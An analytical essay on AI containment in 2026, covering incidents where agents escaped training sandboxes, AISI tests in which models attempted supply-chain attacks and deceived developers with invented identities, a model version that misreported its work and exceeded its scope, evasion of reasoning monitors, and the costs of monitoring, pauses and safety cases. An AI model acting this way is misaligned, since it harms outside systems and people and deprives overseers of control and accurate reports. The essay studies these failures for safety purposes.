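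OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, which suggests it didn't trust the penalty to correct the problem. But a single escape can't show how well the penalty worked overall. Other agents may have reached the same limit and stopped because of the penalty, and nobody outside the company knows how many did.

### AISI's two sets of tests

AISI had its own incident in late July. It found that models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 10 of 122 runs of two hacking challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* attributes the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

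In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. It created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its changes. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The 10 runs out of 122 come to about 8%, but that figure combines seven models, five of which apparently did nothing out of scope. It also isn't a rate for ordinary use, because AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. It is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with real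 people, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

In September, AISI published results from a simulation in which no attack could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It still carried out some of these attacks after AISI reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems.

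Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal might have stopped some of these attacks.

The jump from 6.3% to 29.2% is alarming, but it reflects both willingness and skill, because a run counts only if the model completes the attack. It therefore doesn't show that Astra was 4.6 times as willing to attack. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried or because it tried and failed. AISI did find that Astra took various unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

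The filters that normally block such attacks were off, so the figure is again a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. This could bias the result in either direction, because a model might be more reckless if it thinks nothing is real, or more careful if it thinks it is being tested.

### Better behaviour in ordinary work

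GPT-6 Astra did much better on tasks closer to everyday use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card. OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes at many stages, from the choice of pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning.

The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was flagged 34 times in 54,218 tasks, and Sol 73 times. That is about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol, far below the rates in the hacking tests. These figures are probably the best available indication of how often the models misbehave seriously in ordinary coding. But the flags cover several kinds of misbehaviour, such as bypassing a safeguard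 on live software, so only some of them are for attempts to get out of an environment. Although Astra was flagged less often overall, it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is worrying because stolen credentials can defeat several barriers at once.

Astra often recognises tests, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would remain if it were sure it wasn't being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

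In OpenAI's internal tests, the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI did not release the model, which Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. OpenAI didn't give rates for these failures, so it is unclear how often users would have seen them. But the results show that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, and that tests can still catch this even when models often suspect they are being tested.

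OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which rates the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI therefore seems to have quickly recovered most of the alignment it had lost. But honest reporting was still a weakness, as GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

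Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem harder as models improve. A model can become better at recognising tests without behaving worse outside them, so the scores don't prove him right. But they are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores would have been a year earlier.

### Using models for alignment research

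The most hopeful result came from a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, in which AI agents doing alignment research mitigated all ten failures they were given. If this works more widely, developers could correct bad behaviour faster as their models improve, much as OpenAI hopes to do with security flaws. It would also make Amodei's extra year or two more valuable, since teams of agents could do far more alignment work in that time than people could alone.

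Mitigating a failure means making it rarer or less harmful, which may not be enough if a single escape can do serious damage. The agents were also working on failures that had already been identified. After its September tests, AISI concluded that past incidents are a valuable guide to what to test for, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures no earlier model has shown. It called this "an urgent and open technical question".

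### When fewer attempts don't mean fewer escapes

Even a large improvement in behaviour can be cancelled out by an improvement in skill. In the earlier illustration, a company running 1,000,000 episodes a day could expect one escape a day when a and s were both 0.1%. If training cuts attempts tenfold while the next model becomes ten times as likely to succeed, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.01% × 1% = 1

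which is still one escape a day.

There is evidence that s is rising. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, lacked some standard Windows protections and contained a configuration error that gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. It was also quite different from a training sandbox, so we can't infer from this result what s would be at OpenAI.

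From GPT-5.6 Sol to the models that followed it, serious flags per coding task fell by a factor of about 2.1, while the number of Linux flaws that OpenAI's models could exploit per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.4. Neither figure measures a or s directly, so the comparison is rough, but if a and s had changed by the same factors, escapes per episode would have risen slightly. Halving the rate of misbehaviour may therefore do little more than offset one generation's gain in skill.

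Training can also raise s, the average chance that an attempt succeeds, by removing only the attempts least likely to succeed. Suppose a model makes 900 clumsy attempts a day, which succeed 0.01% of the time, and 100 careful ones, which succeed 1% of the time. The company should expect 1.09 escapes a day, nearly all from the careful attempts. If the grader detects only the clumsy attempts and training eliminates them, attempts fall by 90%, but expected escapes fall by only about 8%, to one a day.

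## What containment costs in useful work

Neither barriers nor training can eliminate escapes, and nearly every control also prevents some useful work, so a developer has to decide how much work to give up to reduce escapes further. Cutting off an agent's internet access stops it from attacking a company online, but also from practising on live websites. If the agent can't install software, it can't misuse a package server, but it will fail any task that needs a missing package. Researchers also lose time when they have to ask for access they used to have by default.

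A developer should tighten a control as long as the expected harm this prevents is greater than the value of the work it costs. For one day:

(E₀ − E₁) × H > C

E₀ is the expected number of escapes per day before the change, and E₁ is the number after it. H is the average harm per escape, and C is the value of the work lost per day. The rule applies to each further step, not to containment as a whole. A first barrier may prevent many escapes, while a fifth prevents very few and loses just as much work, so a developer could be right to build the first and skip the fifth.

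Suppose a control costs $200,000 a day and cuts expected escapes from one every ten days to one every 100. It prevents 0.09 escapes a day, so it is worth having if the average escape does more than about $2.2 million of harm. The company can measure the control's cost fairly well and roughly estimate the escape rates, but it has very little evidence of how much harm an average escape would do.

### Why the harm is hard to estimate

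The average damage per escape depends mostly on disasters that haven't happened. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a future attack that does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. If one escape in 100,000 caused $200 billion of damage, that would add $2 million to the average, almost enough to justify the control in the example. If one in 10,000 did, it would add $20 million, about nine times the amount needed. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 escapes without a disaster to show that disasters are rarer than one in 100,000, and no developer would want to allow that many escapes.

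Even the extent of the harm already done is uncertain. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, says there are "victims of these models we might not know about", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). OpenAI has disclosed that agents built on its platform broke into or damaged the systems of more than 100 organisations, and it is reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to find out what happened.

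Containment reduces the useful work a developer gets from its models, but much of the harm from weak containment falls on outsiders. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore stop tightening its controls too early, even if its estimates are right.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico's podcast that the world should accept some bad things in return for the benefits of AI, and that he would refuse a bargain that ruled out all large cyberattacks, fraud and misuse. But he doesn't accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. He was talking about AI in society, not training environments. A developer who applied his view to training environments would weigh ordinary damage against lost work and set a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. The developer would still have to estimate that chance, which is the hardest part of H.

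### Computing power for monitors

Monitoring is the containment burden with the clearest figure. In August, OpenAI estimated that it uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output. In reinforcement learning, it includes the agents' attempts at their tasks but not the later updates to the model.

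OpenAI's monitors work in stages to save computing power. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These investigators use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

On fixed hardware, work that used to take 100 units of computing power now takes 120, so the company gets

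1 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.83

or about 83% of its former throughput. A set of episodes that used to take 30 days would take 36.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) calls this a severe efficiency tax that takes up a fifth of a computing cluster. The share is closer to a sixth (20 units out of 120), and it applies only to computers doing monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI hasn't said how much of its total computing power it monitors. If monitored inference had made up half the total, the company would need 10% more computing power overall, or would keep about 91% of its throughput.

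If the overhead of containment stays at a constant percentage, it sets a company back only once. A company whose computing power doubled every year would make up for a 20% overhead in a little over three months. But the percentage may rise if stronger models need more checking. In a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post about OpenAI's earlier monitoring, an OpenAI researcher said the company checks each agent's record several times with different models, including older ones. This makes it less likely that one untrustworthy monitor will hide a problem, but each extra check uses computing power.

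### Workloads on hold and engineers moved

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all runs of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. In August it paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure environments.

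OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, which was sensible because stopping alignment research would delay work that could make escape attempts rarer. The company says the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

Business Today reports that, according to Brockman, OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could use AI models to secure its systems. If the projects were similar in size, an eight-week pause would delay two weeks' worth of the department's project work. The department probably lost less than 25% of the value of its work during the sprint, because managers usually pause the least urgent projects first and most of the work can resume later.

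Anthropic also moved engineers to security and safety work. It temporarily halted some of its RL training, as described in Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Much of this cost comes once, when a company rebuilds its environments. Monitoring costs something every day, and so do its false alarms.

### False alarms and the 30-minute rule

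Each top-priority alarm at OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false or pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even a very low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. The table assumes 1,000,000 episodes a day, one real breach a day that the monitors always catch, and three people spending the full 30 minutes on each false alarm.

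| False top-priority alarms | False alarms a day | Staff hours a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 episodes | 10 | 15 | 1 in 11 |
| One per 10,000 episodes | 100 | 150 | 1 in 101 |

With 100 false alarms a day, a new one arrives about every 14 minutes, before staff have finished reviewing the last. Reviewing them all would take about 19 people a full working day, and OpenAI would need reviewers at night too.

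The amount of training time lost depends on how many alarms staff fail to clear and how much of the training they stop in response. If they fail to clear one in ten, and each of these stops a run for two hours, the company loses two hours of one run at 10 false alarms a day. At 100 it loses 20 hours, which would almost halt a run if they all fell on the same one. Stopping a single episode would lose almost no training time, but the July agents worked together, so the other agents might carry on.

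OpenAI's earlier monitoring of its coding agents gives some idea of how often alerts occur in practice. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months and tens of millions of internal coding runs, no real conversation set off a top-level alert. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, that is about 11 to 50 moderate alerts per million runs.

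This is encouraging for ordinary coding but may not apply to frontier training. The highest level in that system was meant for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, while the 30-minute rule covers breaches of security boundaries. Hacking tests are also much harder to monitor, because the permitted work looks like an attack. In June, responders let an ExploitGym run continue after an alert that turned out to be real.

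The rule rightly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But it gives tired staff a reason to declare an alarm false before the half hour is up, because everyone can see the work delayed by an unnecessary pause, while a missed breach may never be discovered. A company could guard against this by having other people recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms.

A company could also make its monitors less sensitive, but they would then miss more real breaches. Better automated investigators could reduce false alarms without missing more breaches, but they would need more computing power. A company that cuts its monitoring budget may therefore have more runs interrupted by false alarms.

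### What a model may miss offline

Engadget reports that OpenAI now trains its frontier models on saved web pages and says live internet access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". Nobody outside the company can yet check how well this works compared with letting models use the open internet, which UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) describes as unknown.

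A stored copy of the web is probably good enough for teaching a model to search and read. It is less useful for tasks where the website has to respond. A live shop can run out of stock, reject a card or change its checkout page overnight, and the recipient of a message may misunderstand it. Developers can build imitation shops and inboxes, but they have to anticipate the difficulties.

Offline training could also make models less safe. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after wrongly concluding that it was in a simulation. A model trained only on imitations of the web might be more likely to make that mistake on the real one, though no published experiment tests this. Developers could compare two models trained on the same budget, one offline and one with supervised live access, but training the second would bring back the risk that offline training is meant to remove.

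Developers could instead try to make models less persistent, but the persistence that leads a model to test its sandbox also makes it more useful. If each attempt at a hard task had an independent 20% chance of success, a model that made ten attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Ideally, a model would keep trying after an ordinary error and stop at a security limit, but a deliberately blocked connection can look the same as a broken one from inside the environment.

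### Tests that need dangerous conditions

Containment can also make security tests less informative. A model might break into a simulated network with five machines and no users, but fail on a real one. It might also fail in the simulation because the test left out something a real attacker would use, such as a public code library. A company that underestimates its model for that reason may release it with weak safeguards.

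Insurance Journal reports that security specialists are debating whether to connect some test environments to the internet, after decades of keeping them isolated. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. The problem he describes is real, but Irregular has an interest in how this debate turns out because it sells such tests and its misconfigured environments gave models internet access by mistake.

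The danger is also greatest in these tests, because developers switch off filters and tell the model to attack. Developers could limit the danger by running most tests offline and allowing live access only where the offline result leaves an important question open. In live tests, the tester could have someone watch the run and restrict the model to a few systems whose owners have agreed to take part. This would cost more per test and allow fewer tests. Safety would still depend on the restriction working, and such restrictions failed in several of this year's incidents.

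### Disconnecting the computers completely

X users keep asking the OpenAI security engineer who argues that sandboxing is tractable why the company can't just disconnect its models from the internet, according to UNN. The most thorough way to do that is an air gap, which leaves no physical or wireless link between the training computers and any outside network.

An air gap protects against software flaws that nobody has found. With one in place, the model that got out through a configuration error in September could not have done so, because there would have been no connection for it to misuse.

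The engineer answers that training runs need many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. With an air gap, someone would have to check each new tool or file, carry it in, and carry the results out. Staff who monitor the runs and can stop them would also have to work on site, because the air gap would cut the outside connections that some monitoring still needs.

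In comments to Fortune quoted by UNN, Steven Adler doubts that the security benefits of moving research teams into data centres would justify the overhead for a company that did so alone. His objection is partly about competition. If every competitor had to do the same, no company would fall behind the others, but research would still slow down.

Whether he is right depends on how much risk remains without the air gap. Suppose one model a year escapes the present barriers, and an air gap would cost $1 million a day in lost work. Even a perfect air gap would pay for itself only if the average escape did more than $365 million of harm. That would be far too much to pay to prevent another Hugging Face attack, but worth paying for someone who thinks an escape has even a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. An air gap also stops protecting anyone once the company releases the model.

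A company can contain some of its work more strictly than the rest. OpenAI already applies its strictest controls to work with Astra and to all hacking-related work. It could air-gap only a small group of runs, such as hacking tests with the filters off, without moving most researchers. If those runs carry most of the risk, this would bring much of the benefit with far less disruption to useful work. But the September escape happened while a model was looking up a blog post's author, so a company can't assume that only hacking tests are dangerous.

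### Defences that others can use

Some containment spending also protects people outside the company. OpenAI's red-teaming led to patches for the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Brockman expects the tools built around OpenAI's hacking models to "generalize as key to how defenders secure themselves", according to ETV Bharat.

If B is the daily value of these benefits to others, the rule becomes

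(E₀ − E₁) × H + B > C

A control that costs $200,000 a day and prevents $150,000 of daily harm to the developer would be worth having if it also prevented more than $50,000 of daily harm to outsiders.

B is large for some controls and close to zero for others. A kernel patch can protect millions of machines if their owners install it before attackers work out the flaw from the published fix. Computing power used for monitoring protects the possible victims of the monitored runs, but it helps other developers only if the company shares its methods. Leaving a training run idle or pausing an engineering project does not benefit outsiders.

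Better hacking models can also help attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* accepts that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. B therefore depends partly on who gets access to the tools. A company can share a patch with everyone, but if it gives everyone the model that found the flaw, some people will use it to look for flaws to attack.

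## What the pauses of 2026 did, and when a pause should start and end

OpenAI and Anthropic halted, delayed or withheld frontier work at least eight times between July and November 2026. When a company stops a training run, it loses all the useful work the run would have done. A pause also prevents escapes only while it lasts, unless something changes before the restart.

| Company, which also decided | Dates | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
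|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From July, lifted one workload at a time | Hugging Face attack | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Work without such tools | Review of each workload |
| Anthropic | From 23 July for hacking tests; several weeks for training | Break-ins during tests | Hacking tests and higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk training | Unclear |
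| OpenAI | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Move to a secure enough environment |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack and Astra's possible rating | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Red-teaming of research environments | Stronger environments and wider monitoring |
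| OpenAI | Until 28 August | The attack and Astra's possible rating | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | A model's escape during training | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Red-teaming | Repairs, better monitoring and a better way to stop runs |
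| OpenAI | From late September | GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results on honesty and scope | The model's public release | Plans for more RL on the same base model | None for this version; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | November to January at least | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | The company's own satisfaction with its progress |

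OpenAI gives the restart date of its largest training run in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its summer halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts of the September pause differ on the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, attributes it to the configuration error that let a model access the internet.

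Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Its pretraining delay was still in effect in early December, and there was no news by then of a further pause or restart at either company.

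### What a company gains by stopping

A pause prevents escapes in two ways. No paused run can produce an escape, and the company may come back with better defences. Suppose it expects r escapes a day before the pause and r′ afterwards. Over a period of T days that includes a pause of D days,

escapes prevented = r × D + (r − r′) × (T − D)

Suppose a company expects one escape every 20 days, pauses for 11 days and halves the rate through its repairs. Over six months (180 days), the pause itself prevents about 0.55 escapes and the repairs prevent about 4.2, so nearly 90% of the benefit comes from the repairs. If the company later catches up on all the missed runs, the pause will have only postponed part of the 0.55.

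The company could have made some of those repairs without stopping. It would then have faced the old risk for 11 more days, which would have added 0.55 escapes on average. A pause is therefore easiest to justify when an escape could do great harm, or when stopping makes the repairs much faster. Staff can't easily remove a shared service while hundreds of running jobs depend on it, and engineers who are keeping a large run going aren't free to secure the next one. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused.

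### What the companies changed

The summer pauses gave OpenAI time to remove shared services that might have had flaws, reduce accounts' permanent access and improve its security logs. OpenAI also closed a gap in its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, it had concentrated its monitors on models in internal use and on frontier RL training, which it thought carried the most risk, and didn't apply them to every run with tools. The attack came from a hacking test. By mid-August, OpenAI's new monitoring also covered such tests and any use of Astra with tools.

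The September pause gave OpenAI time for its red-teaming campaign, the repairs that followed and improvements to its system for shutting down runs.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, protected customers from a model that misreported its work and exceeded its permissions. It came too late to reduce the risk of an escape during training, because OpenAI had already trained the model. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the September pause didn't cover the model and that OpenAI hoped to do more RL on the same base model. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. He may be right, since a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that ignores its users' limits.

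Anthropic's delay is the only one of the eight that began before the developer had built the model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, which makes the models harder to steal, and is gradually replacing outside software with its own. Using its own software should make it less dependent on vendors for fixes, though the new code will have flaws of its own.

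UNN also credits the delay with helping Anthropic find and fix its 18,000 security flaws. But the delay had lasted a month at most when Amodei published that figure, so Anthropic may have fixed many of them before it began. In the backlog model, a company that fixes 200 flaws a day while 50 new ones appear would shrink its backlog by 6,300 in six weeks, about a third of 18,000.

Pretraining carries less risk of an escape than RL with tools, because a model learning to predict text isn't yet running commands. Delaying pretraining helps mainly by giving Anthropic more time to prepare for a stronger model.

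### The 23 days after the August restart

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, 23 days later, a research model reached the live internet. There is a good case that the summer pauses failed. OpenAI had announced new network controls a month earlier, which were meant to keep a single compromised service from letting a model onto the internet. One service still let a model through, although it had been badly configured rather than compromised. The automatic stop didn't work either, and a drill before the restart could have revealed that.

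The opposite reading is that the pauses worked, because the second escape was far smaller and OpenAI caught it much sooner. OpenAI learned of its part in the July attack a week after the attack ended. In September, one model reached one outside chatbot, and staff stopped the run within about three hours. OpenAI's replay of the July records through its new monitors also supports this reading.

Some of this difference had little to do with the pauses. The July agents were working together on hacking tasks with their filters off, while the September model had an ordinary search task and found a gap that gave it only limited access. A wider gap could have allowed much more damage in the time it took to stop the run.

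The interval between restart and escape is also weak evidence of how often escapes now happen. If they occur at random at a constant rate, a first escape after 23 days is consistent with an average gap of anywhere from about six days to about two and a half years (a 95% confidence interval). The summer repairs may therefore have achieved anything from very little to a great deal.

The evidence suggests that the pauses helped OpenAI detect problems but not prevent them. OpenAI's monitoring improved because of the pauses, and it then worked when it was needed. But OpenAI resumed without finding a faulty network filter and a broken stop mechanism, both of which it could have tested. That counts more against when it restarted than against its decision to pause.

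### Whether a pause only fixes the known gap

One objection to pausing is that a company fixes the flaw it knows about and then restarts with others still unfixed. OpenAI did something like this in early July, before the main attack. It repaired its package server and resumed its hacking tests, and within days agents got out through a different flaw.

The September pause went further because OpenAI also searched for other ways out and found several that no incident had revealed. A pause can therefore do more than repair the known gap if the company uses it to attack its own systems. It can't show that no gaps remain, but some of the changes, such as removing a service, also protect against undiscovered flaws.

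### What should trigger a pause

A pause is easiest to defend after an incident, because staff don't have to argue about whether the danger is real, but by then something has already gone wrong. An incident also triggers a pause only if the company notices it and takes it seriously. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and June 2026, but staff let the suspicious run continue.

A capability threshold can trigger a pause before any incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, and its top capability level is Critical. Under one part of the hacking definition, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows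 release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework requires.

OpenAI acted on doubt here, before it had a firm result, which is sensible when a test may underestimate a model. Reaching the threshold led to stricter safeguards and a short delay, but it didn't stop Astra's release. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities.

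The Critical threshold also wouldn't have prevented the July attack. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were below it. A threshold measures what a model can do, but the chance of an escape also depends on what the model tends to do and the barriers around it. A fairly capable model in a badly secured environment may be more dangerous than a stronger model in a well-secured one.

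On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a series of shared limits. Developers could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. According to an AI-assisted summary of the post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model has reached a limit. Developers can calculate perplexity often and with little compute, but it doesn't directly show whether a model can break out of a virtual machine. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

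A missing safety argument can also trigger a pause. If a company has to show that a run is safe before continuing it, any doubt or gap in the evidence keeps the run on hold, whereas the other triggers let training continue until someone finds a reason to stop it. Anthropic's November delay was close to this, because the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and safety for its next generation of models than it had reached at the time.

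### Safety cases before training continues

In September, OpenAI proposed safety documents, ideally full safety cases, that would make the missing-evidence trigger a routine part of frontier RL training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, whereas OpenAI would apply them during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

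Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report whose title translates as "OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines", describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the case, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
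3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new flaw in the software, the company immediately begins a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

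The fifth step may matter most for a company whose models keep finding flaws. An agent might defeat a barrier that a safety case depends on only days after the case is written. Under the rule, the run stays paused until the team can defend the case again, so nobody has to persuade a busy training team to stop. If models find hundreds of flaws a week, though, the company also needs a quick way to tell which of them affect a case. Otherwise it will either stop constantly or start ignoring the rule.

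The fourth step would have helped little in June, because staff responded to the alert about the package server but concluded that the run could continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly.

The guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a limit above which a run would be blocked, according to The Indian Express. Astra recognised about half of its tests, so a company that set the limit at 30% would have blocked the run, but one that set it at 80% would not.

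Mowshowitz isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but he thinks it would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI had begun implementing it internally when it published the guidelines, and by November it had introduced safety cases for some runs. Outsiders can't yet judge whether those cases contain serious arguments or only satisfy a formal requirement.

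### How much to stop

A narrow pause disrupts less work, but the problem that prompted it may also affect runs that continue. If one agent gets out through a network service, every other run that uses the service is also exposed. OpenAI took this into account in September by pausing training, testing and tool use with all its most capable models. Its July halt was similarly broad at first.

The Indian Express notes that the safety-case guidelines cover RL training but not the use of models inside or outside the company. A hacking test like the one behind the July attack falls somewhere between training and use. The safety reviews that OpenAI requires between stages narrow this gap, but they aren't the same as a safety case that has to hold throughout a run.

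Research usually continues during a pause, so critics may reasonably ask how much has stopped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest runs stayed on hold. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research at Anthropic will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If that research recovers two of the six weeks, the company has slowed down by four. A team that finds a more efficient training method in December might even start in January with a better plan than it had in November.

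But a company that stopped all research would learn nothing about how its next models behave. OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. It also needed its best hacking models for the red-teaming in September. Exempting smaller runs from a pause makes sense if they have fewer tools, less computing power and close supervision, but less sense if their main purpose is to improve capabilities. A company could show the difference by publishing how much computing power it uses for safety work and for improving capabilities during a pause.

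### When to start again

None of the pauses in the table had a published test with a clear pass mark. In August, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest run, but didn't say how much would be enough. Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A vague condition for ending a pause leaves room for judgement, which is useful when nobody knows what the next problem will look like. It also makes it easy for a company to restart just to stay on schedule. A company that announces its conditions at the start of a pause would find it harder to lower the standard later, and outsiders could check whether it had met them.

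A resumption test has to rely on deliberate attacks, drills and inspection, because waiting for a clean record isn't practical. By the rule of three, a company that wants to show it has no more than one escape a month would need about 90 days of normal operation without one. In trials at a tenth of the usual volume, gathering the same evidence would take about 900 days.

The September escape suggests some of what the test should include. Staff could confirm that the environment can't reach the internet through any service it uses, including those they think are harmless. They could hold an unannounced shutdown drill. They could also have red-team agents attack the repaired system with an agreed amount of computing power, since attacks made before the repairs prove little about the repaired system. Someone who didn't make the repairs should check them.

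OpenAI met at least part of this standard through red-teaming and repairs before it resumed on 1 October. But it published its account 22 days later, so nobody outside the company could challenge the evidence before the restart.

### Who decides

Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines would make it easier for one senior person to stop a training run.

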